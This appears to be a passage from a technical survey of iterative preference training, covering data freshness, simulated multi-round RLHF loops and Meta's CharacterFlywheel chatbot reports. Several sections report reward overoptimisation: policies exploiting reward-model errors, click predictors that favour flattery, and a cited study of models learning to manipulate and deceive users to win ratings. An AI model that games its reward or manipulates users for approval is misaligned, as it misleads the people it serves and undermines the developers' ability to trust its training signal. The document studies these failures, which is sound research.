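In mathematics, refreshing the data every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, and both clearly beat offline training. For user requests, occasional refreshing also recovered most of the benefit, except on Arena-Hard, where refreshing every ten updates scored seven points below fully online training, a gap larger than the benchmark's margin of error. With an older GPT-4 model as the judge, the two scored almost the same.

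Infrequent refreshing saves time because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the next update, but it can also harm training. For user requests, refreshing every 100 updates made training too unstable at the settings Lanchantin and colleagues used. In the experiment on shortening mathematical solutions described earlier, a delay of at most 50 updates was harmful. That experiment used SFT on only correct answers, so the tolerable delay probably depends on the loss as well as the task.

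All the labels came from a program or a frozen reward model, so the experiment tests how fresh the responses need to be. The reward model gave higher scores to long responses, and in the online and semi-online runs the policy learned to write longer ones. Generating fresh responses more often cannot correct this bias. Lanchantin and colleagues instead accounted for length when choosing which version of each policy to keep.

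The schedule would also be awkward with human raters. On user requests, one pass over the 1,000 training prompts took about 32 updates, so ten updates used roughly 310 pairs. A full run of 1,500 updates would need about 47,000 comparisons, similar to Anthropic's base set, but spread over 150 rounds, while Anthropic's project had about five. The periodic procedure in the Google DeepMind experiment collected 25,600 comparisons between updates and still beat offline training, which is more encouraging for a developer who can manage only a few rounds.

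### When the model's own responses are too poor

Fresh responses can also be worse than old ones. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models with DPO on either stored or on-policy pairs. The stored pairs were UltraFeedback responses written by other models, and the on-policy pairs were two responses that the current policy wrote to each of the same prompts. Both sets had the same number of comparisons and were labelled by PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters.

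The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, corrected for length, after one round of training. The last column shows how often PairRM ranked the starting model's own responses above the stored ones.

| Model | Start | After stored pairs | After on-policy pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
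| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |

On-policy data improved Llama-3 three times as much as stored data did, but it improved Zephyr less than half as much as stored data did and made Phi-2 worse. One likely reason is that Llama-3 had already been through preference training, while the other two had been through only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If a model can write only clumsy letters to a landlord, choosing between two of them reveals little about what a good letter looks like.

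After a first round on stored pairs, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own responses, reaching 33.3, but only 3.0 points from a second round on stored pairs. Two rounds on its own responses brought it to only 19.2.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model captures little of what the rater likes and improves most when trained on varied responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already produce fairly good responses and improves most when trained on high-quality ones.

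To separate the effects of quality and variety from the effect of who wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than the stored responses but less varied. At the start, the Llama-3 pairs added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the stored pairs. After a round on stored pairs, they added 8.6, compared with 3.0 for more stored pairs. This fits the account, since Llama-3's responses were off-policy for Zephyr in both cases. Zephyr's own responses did even better than Llama-3's in the second round, although that difference disappears without the correction for length.

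A developer can check which stage a model is in before paying for a full training run:

1. Have the current policy write two responses to each of about 2,000 prompts.
2. Have the preference model compare each of them with each of two stored responses to the same prompt.
3. If the stored responses win more often, train on stored pairs. Otherwise, train on the policy's own.

Sun and colleagues estimate that the check takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of training. It correctly identified the better type of data in most of their tests, including those with two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. One exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. The check came out 58% to 42% in favour of on-policy data, but stored data then added 8.5 points and on-policy data added 5.5.

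The boundary between the stages depends on the model, the stored dataset and the preference model, so a better dataset or a preference model that favors different responses would move it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that changing the mixture gradually may work better than switching suddenly.

PairRM labelled both the stored and the on-policy responses, so neither side had an advantage in fresh labels, and the experiment tests which responses a rater should see. If the result holds for human raters, a developer with a weak model should first ask them to compare varied responses from other models, and later the model's own. This is a good argument for mixed data, but the approach still involves a second round of human labels.

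### Making old responses work as well as new ones

*Humanline* keeps the old responses and changes the objective. It draws on prospect theory, an account from behavioural economics of how people judge gambles. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones. *Humanline* argues that training data should match the probabilities people perceive in a model's output. Sampling from the current policy comes fairly close, and carefully choosing which parts of old data to learn from might too.

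In practice this means two changes, which work with DPO, GRPO and similar methods.

The first is to keep updating the reference policy. Ordinary offline DPO scores each response by how much its probability has changed from the starting model. Once a pair's preferred response scores well above the other, the pair has little further effect on training. If the difference in scores is 2, for example, the pair's update has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.5 at the start. The new version replaces the reference every few updates with a very recent copy of the policy. This returns the difference to nearly zero and the weight to about 0.5, so the pair continues to affect training.

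The second change limits the effect of individual tokens. For each token, the method divides the policy's probability by the reference's and clips the ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. If the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 50%, the ratio is 5. The method counts it as 4.48, and the token has no further effect on that update.

The main test used stored responses to UltraFeedback prompts and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With the ordinary objectives, online training achieved win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training on the same number of examples. With the new objectives, offline training matched online training, and with GRPO it was more than six times as fast. Updating the reference accounted for most of the improvement, but offline training needed both changes to match online training.

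In an experiment on mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model sampled new solutions only once every 64 updates. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse on this schedule than with new solutions at every update, but the modified version matched the 59.3% accuracy of fully online training. The reference had to change less often here, every 12 to 24 updates, because changing it at every update made training collapse.

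Old data works only if it resembles what the model would write itself. Training on the quarter of stored responses to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability gave much worse results than training on the rest. The typical probability per token in that quarter was between about 36% and 70%. This agrees with the theory of coverage and with Tang and colleagues' finding that training data should be close to the policy's own output.

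*Humanline* states as an assumption, without offering evidence, that people perceive a model's responses the way they perceive gambles. The two changes might work for a simpler reason, such as keeping old pairs useful while preventing sudden jumps in probability. In the DPO version, nothing in the loss holds the policy near its starting point, so small preferences can build up, as described earlier for a moving KL penalty. A short experiment may not reveal this buildup.

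A reward model labelled the data for both the online and the offline runs, and neither run updated it with new human labels. Offline training therefore matched an online method that used no fresh human feedback. This is good evidence that a developer can do less sampling, but it doesn't show what new human labels would have added.

### Scoring every token in advance

On-policy distillation normally requires running the teacher model throughout training to compute the teacher's probability for each token the student generates.

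In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai (2026) first train a student model by supervised fine-tuning on a teacher model's demonstrations. The student then generates one response to each prompt, and the teacher scores every token once. The student trains on these stored scores, so the teacher doesn't have to run during this last stage. For a student with 8 billion parameters, this method cut processor time from 120 hours to 30.

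At the beginning of training, the stored responses are on-policy, so the average update is the same as in the live version. Wu and colleagues prove that the two updates differ by a limited amount at most while the student stays close to its starting point. The difference matters more if different teachers supplied the demonstrations and the scores. Using different teachers lowered one mathematics score by 6.8 points with stored scores and by 3.7 with a live teacher. A follow-up, *Lightning OPD 2.0* (2026), is about the style bias that can arise when the teachers differ.

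The original experiments covered mathematics and code. In *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a longer task, in which the student answers questions by searching for information over several steps. The table gives average accuracy for mathematics and code. For search, it gives a score based on the words the student's answer shares with the correct one.

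| Student and task | After SFT | Live teacher | Stored scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 50.8 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, code | 40.8 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 47.6 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, code | 32.6 | 41.8 | 41.5 |
| 4 billion parameters, search, general teacher | 45.2 | 48.4 | 42.1 |
| 4 billion parameters, search, specialist teacher | 47.8 | 49.6 | 44.5 |

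On search, training on stored scores after SFT lowered performance on all five benchmarks with both teachers, while training with a live teacher raised the average.

This is probably because a stored score covers only the token that the student wrote. Suppose the student wrote "If you do not repair the boiler, I will sue" and gave "sue" a probability of 80%, while the teacher would have given it 50%. Training on the stored score pushes "sue" down toward 50% but doesn't control which words gain the lost probability, so it may be spread over many poor choices. With a live teacher, the student would sometimes write one of those words and receive a score for it.

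The measurements fit this explanation. After training on stored scores, the student spread its probability over more words and moved further from the teacher. The student and teacher also differed more on search than on mathematics from the start. The general teacher gave a much lower probability to 27% of the student's tokens on search, compared with 13% in mathematics. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* does not claim that this caused the lower scores.

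The paper's proposed remedy is to store more information about the same old responses. At selected points, the dataset records the teacher's probabilities for several likely words instead of one. This raised the search scores to 49.5 with the general teacher and 50.5 with the specialist, slightly above live training, while using about a tenth of the processor time.

None of this can replace human labels directly, because the teacher scores each token separately, while a person only chooses between two letters. The closest human equivalent to per-token scores would be a correction or a written critique, and Ye and Benton found that model-written critiques worked better than scores. A developer who can run only one round of human feedback might therefore gain more by asking for corrections than for choices, but none of these experiments tested that with people.

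## Simulations of many rounds

Most of the experiments above ran for only a few rounds, too few to show whether the model keeps improving, levels off or breaks down. Researchers have studied this with simulated raters and users, in experiments ranging from four rounds of RLHF to a year of nightly fine-tuning.

### Four rounds with an unchanging rater

Wolf and colleagues studied how overoptimisation develops over four rounds of RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. Each round had three steps:

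1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated rater picks the better one.
2. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, learns from these choices.
3. The policy trains against the small reward model for 6,000 steps.

Every round used the same instructions but new responses and labels. During training, Wolf and colleagues also used both the small reward model and the simulated rater to score the policy's responses to 2,000 other instructions. A growing gap between the two scores was a sign of overoptimisation.

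In the first round, the rater's score fell sharply once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model still scored above zero at the same divergence. The gap between the two scores narrowed with each round, but the gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

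These policies moved unusually far because the KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), so a developer with a stronger penalty might never see the collapse at 200.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had predicted in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* that rounds would reduce one kind of overoptimisation but not another. Fresh labels can correct a reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar responses. But its scores for familiar responses also contain some random error, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing responses that were overrated by chance.

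Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. A response that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point above average in true quality. Fresh labels don't change this if the error stays as large. If more labels reduce the error's variance to 0.25, a response with the same score is expected to be 1.6 points above average. Wolf and colleagues did not measure the two kinds separately, but their results fit the prediction.

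Gains also levelled off in *DRIFT* (2025), which used records of real users' dissatisfaction to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's score rose through the fourth round, reaching 52.5, then fell to 51.2 in the fifth.

### Fresher data or more data

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to train the reward model in later rounds: on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from every round. They restarted the policy from the SFT model each time.

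Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round the pool contained 4,000 comparisons, so this advantage may come from the amount of data. Wolf and colleagues give the same explanation, because earlier work found that reward models trained on more data are harder to overoptimise.

The other two conditions are better tests of freshness. A reward model trained on only the latest comparisons had 1,000 of them in the fourth round, as in the first, and they covered the same instructions. The policy also started from the same place. The difference was that a trained policy had written the responses instead of the SFT model, and this was enough to prevent the collapse. The equal sample from every round prevented it too. (The condition with only the latest data rests on four training runs, while the others had eight.)

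The mixed sample did slightly better than the latest data alone. One likely reason is that a restarted policy first writes the older kind of response and later the newer kind, so the reward model has to score both.

As in Anthropic's equal-size test, however, the later data depended on earlier labels. The simulated rater had to label 3,000 comparisons before the fourth set of 1,000 could be produced. Wolf and colleagues did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the SFT model's responses, so their experiment can't show whether four rounds of 1,000 labels are better than one round of 4,000. The periodic procedure of Asghari and colleagues did win a comparison in which the total number of labels was equal, but it used far more labels per round.

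Pooling may also be safer in this simulation than with human raters, whose old labels can go out of date. If a developer has changed the instructions for raters, the pool will contain contradictory labels, and the developer may need to relabel or remove the old ones.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds instead of pooling the data. They averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score for each response, or averaged the models' parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters worked little better than using only the latest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

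### When retraining makes the reward model worse

The size of the reward model also matters in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), which shows that retraining on the policy's own output can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. In the paper's simplest neural-network simulation, a response is a point in a ten-dimensional space, and true quality peaks at one point. The policy first moved towards that point, then drifted away as it exploited errors in the reward model.

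This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality accurately, and a larger one greatly improved the result. The reward model trained on only the 50 most recent examples, which covered about ten rounds at five new examples per round. A loop that pools all its data may behave differently.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the policy should account for how its responses will change the next reward model. In the practical version, the training procedure compares the last two versions of the reward model. If the latest retraining lowered a response's score, the procedure treats that response as overrated and becomes less likely to select it.

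The test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 rounds, with another language model as the rater. A separate model judged the results and preferred the corrected policy to an ordinary one in 55% of comparisons, excluding ties. The figure was 63% for a version that could consult the simulated rater when selecting responses. The ordinary loop could therefore be improved, but this test does not show that it did worse than training on a fixed dataset.

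Fresh labels can also reinforce an unwanted habit if it tends to appear in the better responses. In an experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), pooling and restarting suppressed such a habit only in the fifth round, and response quality then improved more slowly.

### Restarting or continuing

Wolf and colleagues found that the most reliable choice was to start each round from the SFT model, even though this meant discarding the policy trained in the previous round. With the same sampled preference data, a restarted policy improved in every round. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average score from the simulated rater did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

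One reason is that long training makes a policy's responses less varied, which leaves fewer good alternatives for later rounds to reinforce.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a point between the last round's initial and final parameters. These policies improved steadily on average and did better with a larger reward model, but the ones that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Wolf and colleagues suggest that this method might eventually match or overtake restarting, which gives up any gains from a longer training run.

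The comparison between restarting and continuing also varied the amount of training. After four rounds, a continued policy had trained for 24,000 steps and a restarted one for 6,000. Some of the damage to the continued policy may come from too much training rather than from continuing itself. Training the continued policy for 1,500 steps per round, for the same total of 6,000, would help separate the two explanations.

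DPO shows a similar difference. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models an artificial trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each round, they trained the model to prefer the latest model's responses to the original model's, without anyone judging the responses. This imitates users who always prefer recent output, for example because they have got used to it.

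The trait often grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's model, though the responses remained fairly coherent. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait grew only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and it stopped growing after the second round.

Restarting changed both the starting point and the reference for the KL penalty, because Roe and colleagues measured the penalty from whichever model began the round. When the reference moves with the policy, theory predicts the growth seen under continued training. To test whether the starting point also matters, they would need to continue training from the latest model but keep the original model as the reference.

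The choice of reference model can affect the results. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the win rate of ordinary DPO in rounds fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. With an average of the past models as the reference, the third-round win rate was 31.6%, and with a weighted average it was 38.8%.

SFT was much less likely to strengthen a trait. In each round, Roe and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's responses, and the trait usually stayed level or faded. In the few cases where it grew, the result was fragile. In one of them, the model ended up writing little except emojis, and when the researchers repeated the run ten times with new random seeds, the trait never grew.

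SFT trains each model to imitate the previous model's responses, including their errors, while this form of DPO rewards differing from the original model. Selecting among the responses before SFT would also shift the model in a consistent direction, as it does in the theory of curated data.

### A year of nightly lessons

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested SFT with such selection over a much longer period, in 127 simulated runs. Apart from a six-day pilot, the runs lasted from 14 days to a year. Most used a model with 0.6 billion parameters as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

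Each day the model attempted 30 new tasks, such as finding men's loafers in a given size and price range, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts the model should learn from. At night the model trained on those attempts, which Kongsilp calls lessons, along with recent lessons from earlier nights. This training changed only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and the model continued from the same adapter the next day. Regular exams, scored from 0 to 100, measured its progress on 50 tasks it never trained on.

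The first experiment compared five conditions, with five runs each. One self-judged run crashed, so its average covers four.

| Judge | What the judge used | Score on day 7 | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 62 | 63 |
| User's stated verdict | The simulated user's reaction, read without error | not reported | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own actions and the purchase | 55 | 27 |
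| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 45 | 23 |
| No learning | Nothing | not reported | 14 |

A model that judged its own work improved almost as fast as one trained on the true outcome, then got worse. When Kongsilp ran the self-judging model with feedback for a year, its average score rose from 15 to a peak of 52 around day six, was back at 15 by day 14, and ended at 5. A single year-long run that used the true outcome reached 64 by day 14 and still scored 61 at the end. Three other adapter designs, two of which froze older parameters to protect them, did not stop the decline under self-judging.

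Between 17% and 47% of the self-judged lessons were failed attempts, which probably contributed to the decline. But the model could also retry once when any judge except the true outcome rejected an attempt, and a successful retry became both a lesson and a preference pair for DPO. These extra pairs may also have contributed to the decline.

The model also learned a narrower skill than one might infer from its scores, mostly how to finish a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. With the true outcome as judge, it bought something in 99% of them by day 14, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, it had stopped buying almost entirely. A subtler skill might take longer to learn, and perhaps longer to lose.

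Kongsilp did not compare nightly training with training on a fixed dataset. But even with the true outcome as judge, the model improved very little after the first week, and by then it had probably seen fewer than 150 lessons. A fixed set of those lessons might have worked just as well. Later rounds would matter more if the shop or its customers changed.

### Polite users and failed attempts

In that experiment, the simulated user said one of a few fixed sentences depending on the result. Kongsilp then made the user more realistic, so that it might complain, give up politely, reply vaguely or move on without comment. A separate small model, called a feedback reader here, used these reactions to select which attempts became lessons. It had no access to the results, and its parameters stayed fixed, so the assistant's training could not affect its standards.

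One version of the reader rated only how satisfied the user seemed. Two of its five runs scored 55 and 57 on day 14, close to the 62 reached with the true outcome. The other three fell to 3 or below after the first night and never recovered. Each of those three had learned from between one and three failed attempts that ended with the user politely giving up. The reader gave the highest possible score to one attempt in which the assistant had bought nothing and the user replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!"

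Kongsilp then built a two-question version of the reader. The first question is whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and the reader scores the reaction only if it is. On the same recorded reactions, this version misclassified 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the single-question reader. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

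With the two-question reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth collapsed after learning on the first night from a single reaction in which the user politely gave up. Kongsilp had seen the earlier failures and included a very similar reaction in the instructions for labelling the new reader's training data, so this was not an independent test of the reader.

The four good runs then fell from scores of 36 to 44 on day 30 to scores of 9 to 22 on day 60, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. By then, they were no better than models that judged themselves. The reader accepted only about two lessons a day, while the true outcome supplied about 20.

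Kongsilp does not know why they faded, but repetition is one possible cause. The nightly training used roughly the latest 40 to 50 lessons, so each lesson stayed in use for about three weeks at two lessons a day, but only about two days at 20 a day. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether a shortage of lessons is enough to cause the fading.

### When users cannot see the result

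Even a model that interprets users' reactions perfectly can learn from them only what the users know. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service task in which the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who saw the conversation but not the database. In one case, a customer asked the assistant to cancel all their flights, the assistant failed to do so, and the customer thanked it anyway.

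The reader correctly classified such customers as satisfied, so 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures. The table shows the share of exam tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed before training and after 30 days, averaged over three runs.

| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (no practice) | Lessons that were successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% to 35% | 11% to 6% | 32% to 10% | 100% |
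| Customers' reactions | 25% to 2% | 11% to 3% | 33% to 8% | 20% |

Learning from reactions lowered the overall score from 23% to 4%. The exams were small, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points as noise, but the score on airline tasks fell by much more than that. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, learning from reactions did no worse than learning from the true outcome, with final scores of 15% and 13% respectively.

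Selecting lessons by the true outcome also lowered the larger model's overall score, to 13%, although every lesson was correct. About three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, which the model was already better at. Training only on successes can therefore make a dataset less balanced with each round, as Ferbach and colleagues saw with images that were easy to classify. A developer could limit how many lessons come from each kind of task, but Kongsilp did not test this.

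When users cannot check a result, a policy can also gain approval in other ways. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes repeated rounds of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It attributes the resulting manipulation to imperfect feedback rather than the training algorithm, so changing the algorithm would not remove the cause.

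### How a few bad lessons take over

Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, or −0.61 excluding the runs judged by the true outcome. But the relationship is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces almost nothing except failures for the judge to accept.

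Suppose the model succeeds at a proportion $p$ of its tasks, and the judge accepts a proportion $a$ of the successes and $f$ of the failures. The share of failures among the lessons is then

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pa+(1-p)f}$$

If the judge accepts 40% of successful attempts and 5% of failed ones, and the model succeeds 90% of the time, only about 1% of the accepted attempts it trains on are failures. If the model succeeds 15% of the time, 41% are failures. If training on those failures then lowers its success rate to 2%, the share rises to 86%. This happens because the model produces far fewer successes for the judge to accept, even though the judge is just as accurate.

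A judge therefore has to be most careful at the beginning, when the model is weak. The first night is a better test of this than the overall correlation, because all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a feedback reader in the shop, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or below. None of the other 13 ended that low. A developer could reduce this risk by training first on checked demonstrations and using customers' reactions only once the model succeeds fairly often.

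### Keeping a long loop under control

Kongsilp's exams showed the decline under self-judging within days, even though the model was still accepting its own work. A developer can check for a similar decline with a small set of test tasks whose results someone can verify. The tasks have to stay the same and out of the training data, or a change in the score may reflect a change in the test. With 50 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of up to about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse, but a gradual decline may become clear only after several exams or with a larger test.

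The exams are useful only if the developer acts on them. Under self-judging with feedback, restoring the version from around day six would have kept the average score at about 52 instead of 5. With the two-question reader, stopping on day 14 would have preserved most of the improvement. Ye and Benton ended their rounds by a similar rule. A developer who picks the best of many versions will sometimes pick one that scored well by luck, so the developer should also check the chosen version on a separate test.

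Pooling and restarting are particularly useful together when some feedback turns out to be wrong. A developer who has kept every lesson can remove the bad ones and train again from the original model. This doesn't work if each night's training continues from the previous night's model, because deleting a lesson doesn't undo its effect on the parameters. Kongsilp's collapsed runs also kept training on their bad lessons, because they produced few good ones to replace them.

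Restarting on the full pool would also have been practical in the shopping experiments. A night's training took one to four minutes on a single processor, and two lessons a day makes only 120 after two months. Nobody has tested whether this would have prevented the slow fading.

A developer filtering feedback first needs to ask whether the user could check the result. A customer's thanks for a letter to a landlord are reasonable evidence about its tone, but someone qualified needs to check its legal claims. Later events, such as a returned purchase or a second request to cancel the same flight, can also show that an earlier thank-you was misleading.

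The right settings for real products may differ from those in the simulations. Larger models may judge their own work better than Kongsilp's did, and larger reward models may be harder to exploit than those of Wolf and colleagues. Real customers may also be more or less polite than the simulated ones, which would change how many failures a system accepts when it judges success by customers' reactions. A developer can measure this before training by having people check the results of a few hundred accepted conversations.

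## Reports from deployed products

A company with a popular product can release a model, collect reactions from real users, train the next version on them and repeat. Several companies have described doing this on a scale that experiments with paid raters cannot match. None of the reports below compares the resulting model with one trained on an equally large fixed dataset, so they don't test the value of training in rounds.

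For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta collected more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. The team reported that a reward model quickly loses accuracy when the chat model starts to write responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, so they collected new comparisons on responses from the latest versions. They trained the early versions only on the best responses sampled from the version just before, and by the third the model had become worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. After that, the team also trained on the best responses from all the earlier versions.

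In 2024, Llama 3 went through six rounds of SFT and DPO, each with new human comparisons and SFT data. The team trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but mostly used the latest batches for DPO because those responses were closest to the current policy's outputs.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta has since given a much fuller account of a different product. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the models behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025. It tested the first seven mainly inside the company, launched the product publicly in July 2024, and then released eight more. Each version went through the same cycle:

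1. Meta logs conversations with the current model, both from the public and from internal testers. It filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the data.
2. Annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, flag faults such as needless refusals, and rewrite poor replies.
3. New reward models train on all the comparisons so far.
4. Meta's models write several replies to recent user messages, and a reward model picks the best ones as SFT targets.
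5. A fresh copy of Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, goes through SFT, a small amount of DPO for urgent safety and style fixes, and reinforcement learning against the reward model.
6. The best candidate goes to a random group of users for a week, while another group keeps the current model.

Both the responses and the human labels are therefore new in every round. Meta also pools its comparisons and restarts from the same base model, the two choices that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulations.

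### Eight tests with users

The last step is an A/B test, and in each one Meta measured engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days on which a user took part, averaged over all users. Depth is the average total activity, such as messages sent, among users who took part at all. The table gives the change in each measure from the model then in use, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns show how often a reward model rated the new version's replies above the old one's, on conversations from the public and from internal testers.

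| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model, public | Reward model, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
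| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The eight models all gained in both breadth and depth, except that V8 declined in breadth and V12 declined in depth. Five of the gains on each measure were statistically significant.

Depth is hard to interpret alone because it leaves out people who stop using the product. If half the users send two messages a week and the other half send ten, a new model that drives away the first half raises the average among remaining users from six to ten, although nobody sends more. Breadth would fall in that case, so gains on both measures, which V11, V13 and V14 clearly made, are more convincing. Over only a week, some of the gain could also come from novelty.

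V12 is the exception. The reward model strongly preferred V12's replies to the old model's on the public's conversations, but preferred the old model's on internal ones. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable. This overoptimisation can happen within a round even if the labels were fresh at the start.

They responded with a rule that the win rate should stay below 65% and ideally near 60%. Their results give this rule little support, because V11 and V14 both exceeded 65% and had the two largest gains in breadth. Disagreement between the two win rates fits the results better. It was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. Either rule would be based on one failure, though, and needs more testing.

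### What the tests can isolate

An A/B test assigns users to models at random, so it is good evidence that the new version caused the difference. But each version contains many changes, and the test can't separate their effects. V9 could draw pictures on request, and in a separate test that feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as V9's total gain. V10 began to send pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for its improvement. At another point they replaced online DPO with GRPO, which raised breadth by 1.5% in a test with the same starting model and data.

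To measure the value of fresh feedback, Meta would have had to train a version such as V11 twice, once with the comparisons collected since V10 and once with an equal number of additional comparisons on older replies. Meta could then have given each copy to a random group of users.

The closest Nie and colleagues came to this comparison was a test of fresh prompts. They ran reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint on conversations with the latest model and, separately, on conversations with earlier versions. The policy trained on conversations with the latest model beat the other by 10.6% in depth and 1.6% in breadth. Both policies wrote their own responses during training and learned from reward-model scores, so differences in the source of the responses or labels don't explain the gap.

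The prompts matter partly because each one includes the chatbot's earlier replies, which a model tends to imitate. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so adding emojis could not raise the policy's reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. A policy may therefore pick up earlier models' habits from old conversations even if the reward is sound.

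Nie and colleagues also found direct evidence that human labels go out of date. Using complete stored conversations, they tested reward models from different months on comparisons from different months. The model trained on data up to mid-November 2024 predicted 61.9% of the choices in the late-December batch. Adding that batch to the training data raised accuracy on it to 74.2%. The larger dataset is unlikely to explain this gain, because on the September batch the September reward model scored 72.5% and the December model, trained on three more batches, scored only 74.2%. The December batch was not harder either, since the updated model did as well on it as on the older ones.

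It is less clear what changed between November and December. The policy, the users' requests and the annotators could all have changed. Nie and colleagues kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant but did not hold any of these three fixed. A better reward model also does not necessarily produce a better policy. Still, a developer who stopped collecting labels in November would have scored December's replies with a reward model that was wrong almost 40% of the time.

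### Clicks, style and safety

Alongside the annotators' choices, Meta had millions of free reactions from users. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, click a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or "love" reaction, or write a comment. They found these predictions too easy to exploit for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a useful question and click it on the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
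- They also click it at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is saying thank you and good night, so the predictor favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative clicks differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests. A predictor can therefore do well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the reply.
- Predictors gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns.

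After V12 failed, Meta used two of the signals, continuing and thumbs-up, only to help rank candidate replies for SFT. The main reward still came from the annotators' comparisons, which were also noisy. When three people judged each pair, training improved a reward model's accuracy by about four points on pairs where all three agreed, but by about one point at most on pairs with a single random label. A company that tests on single labels could easily miss real progress.

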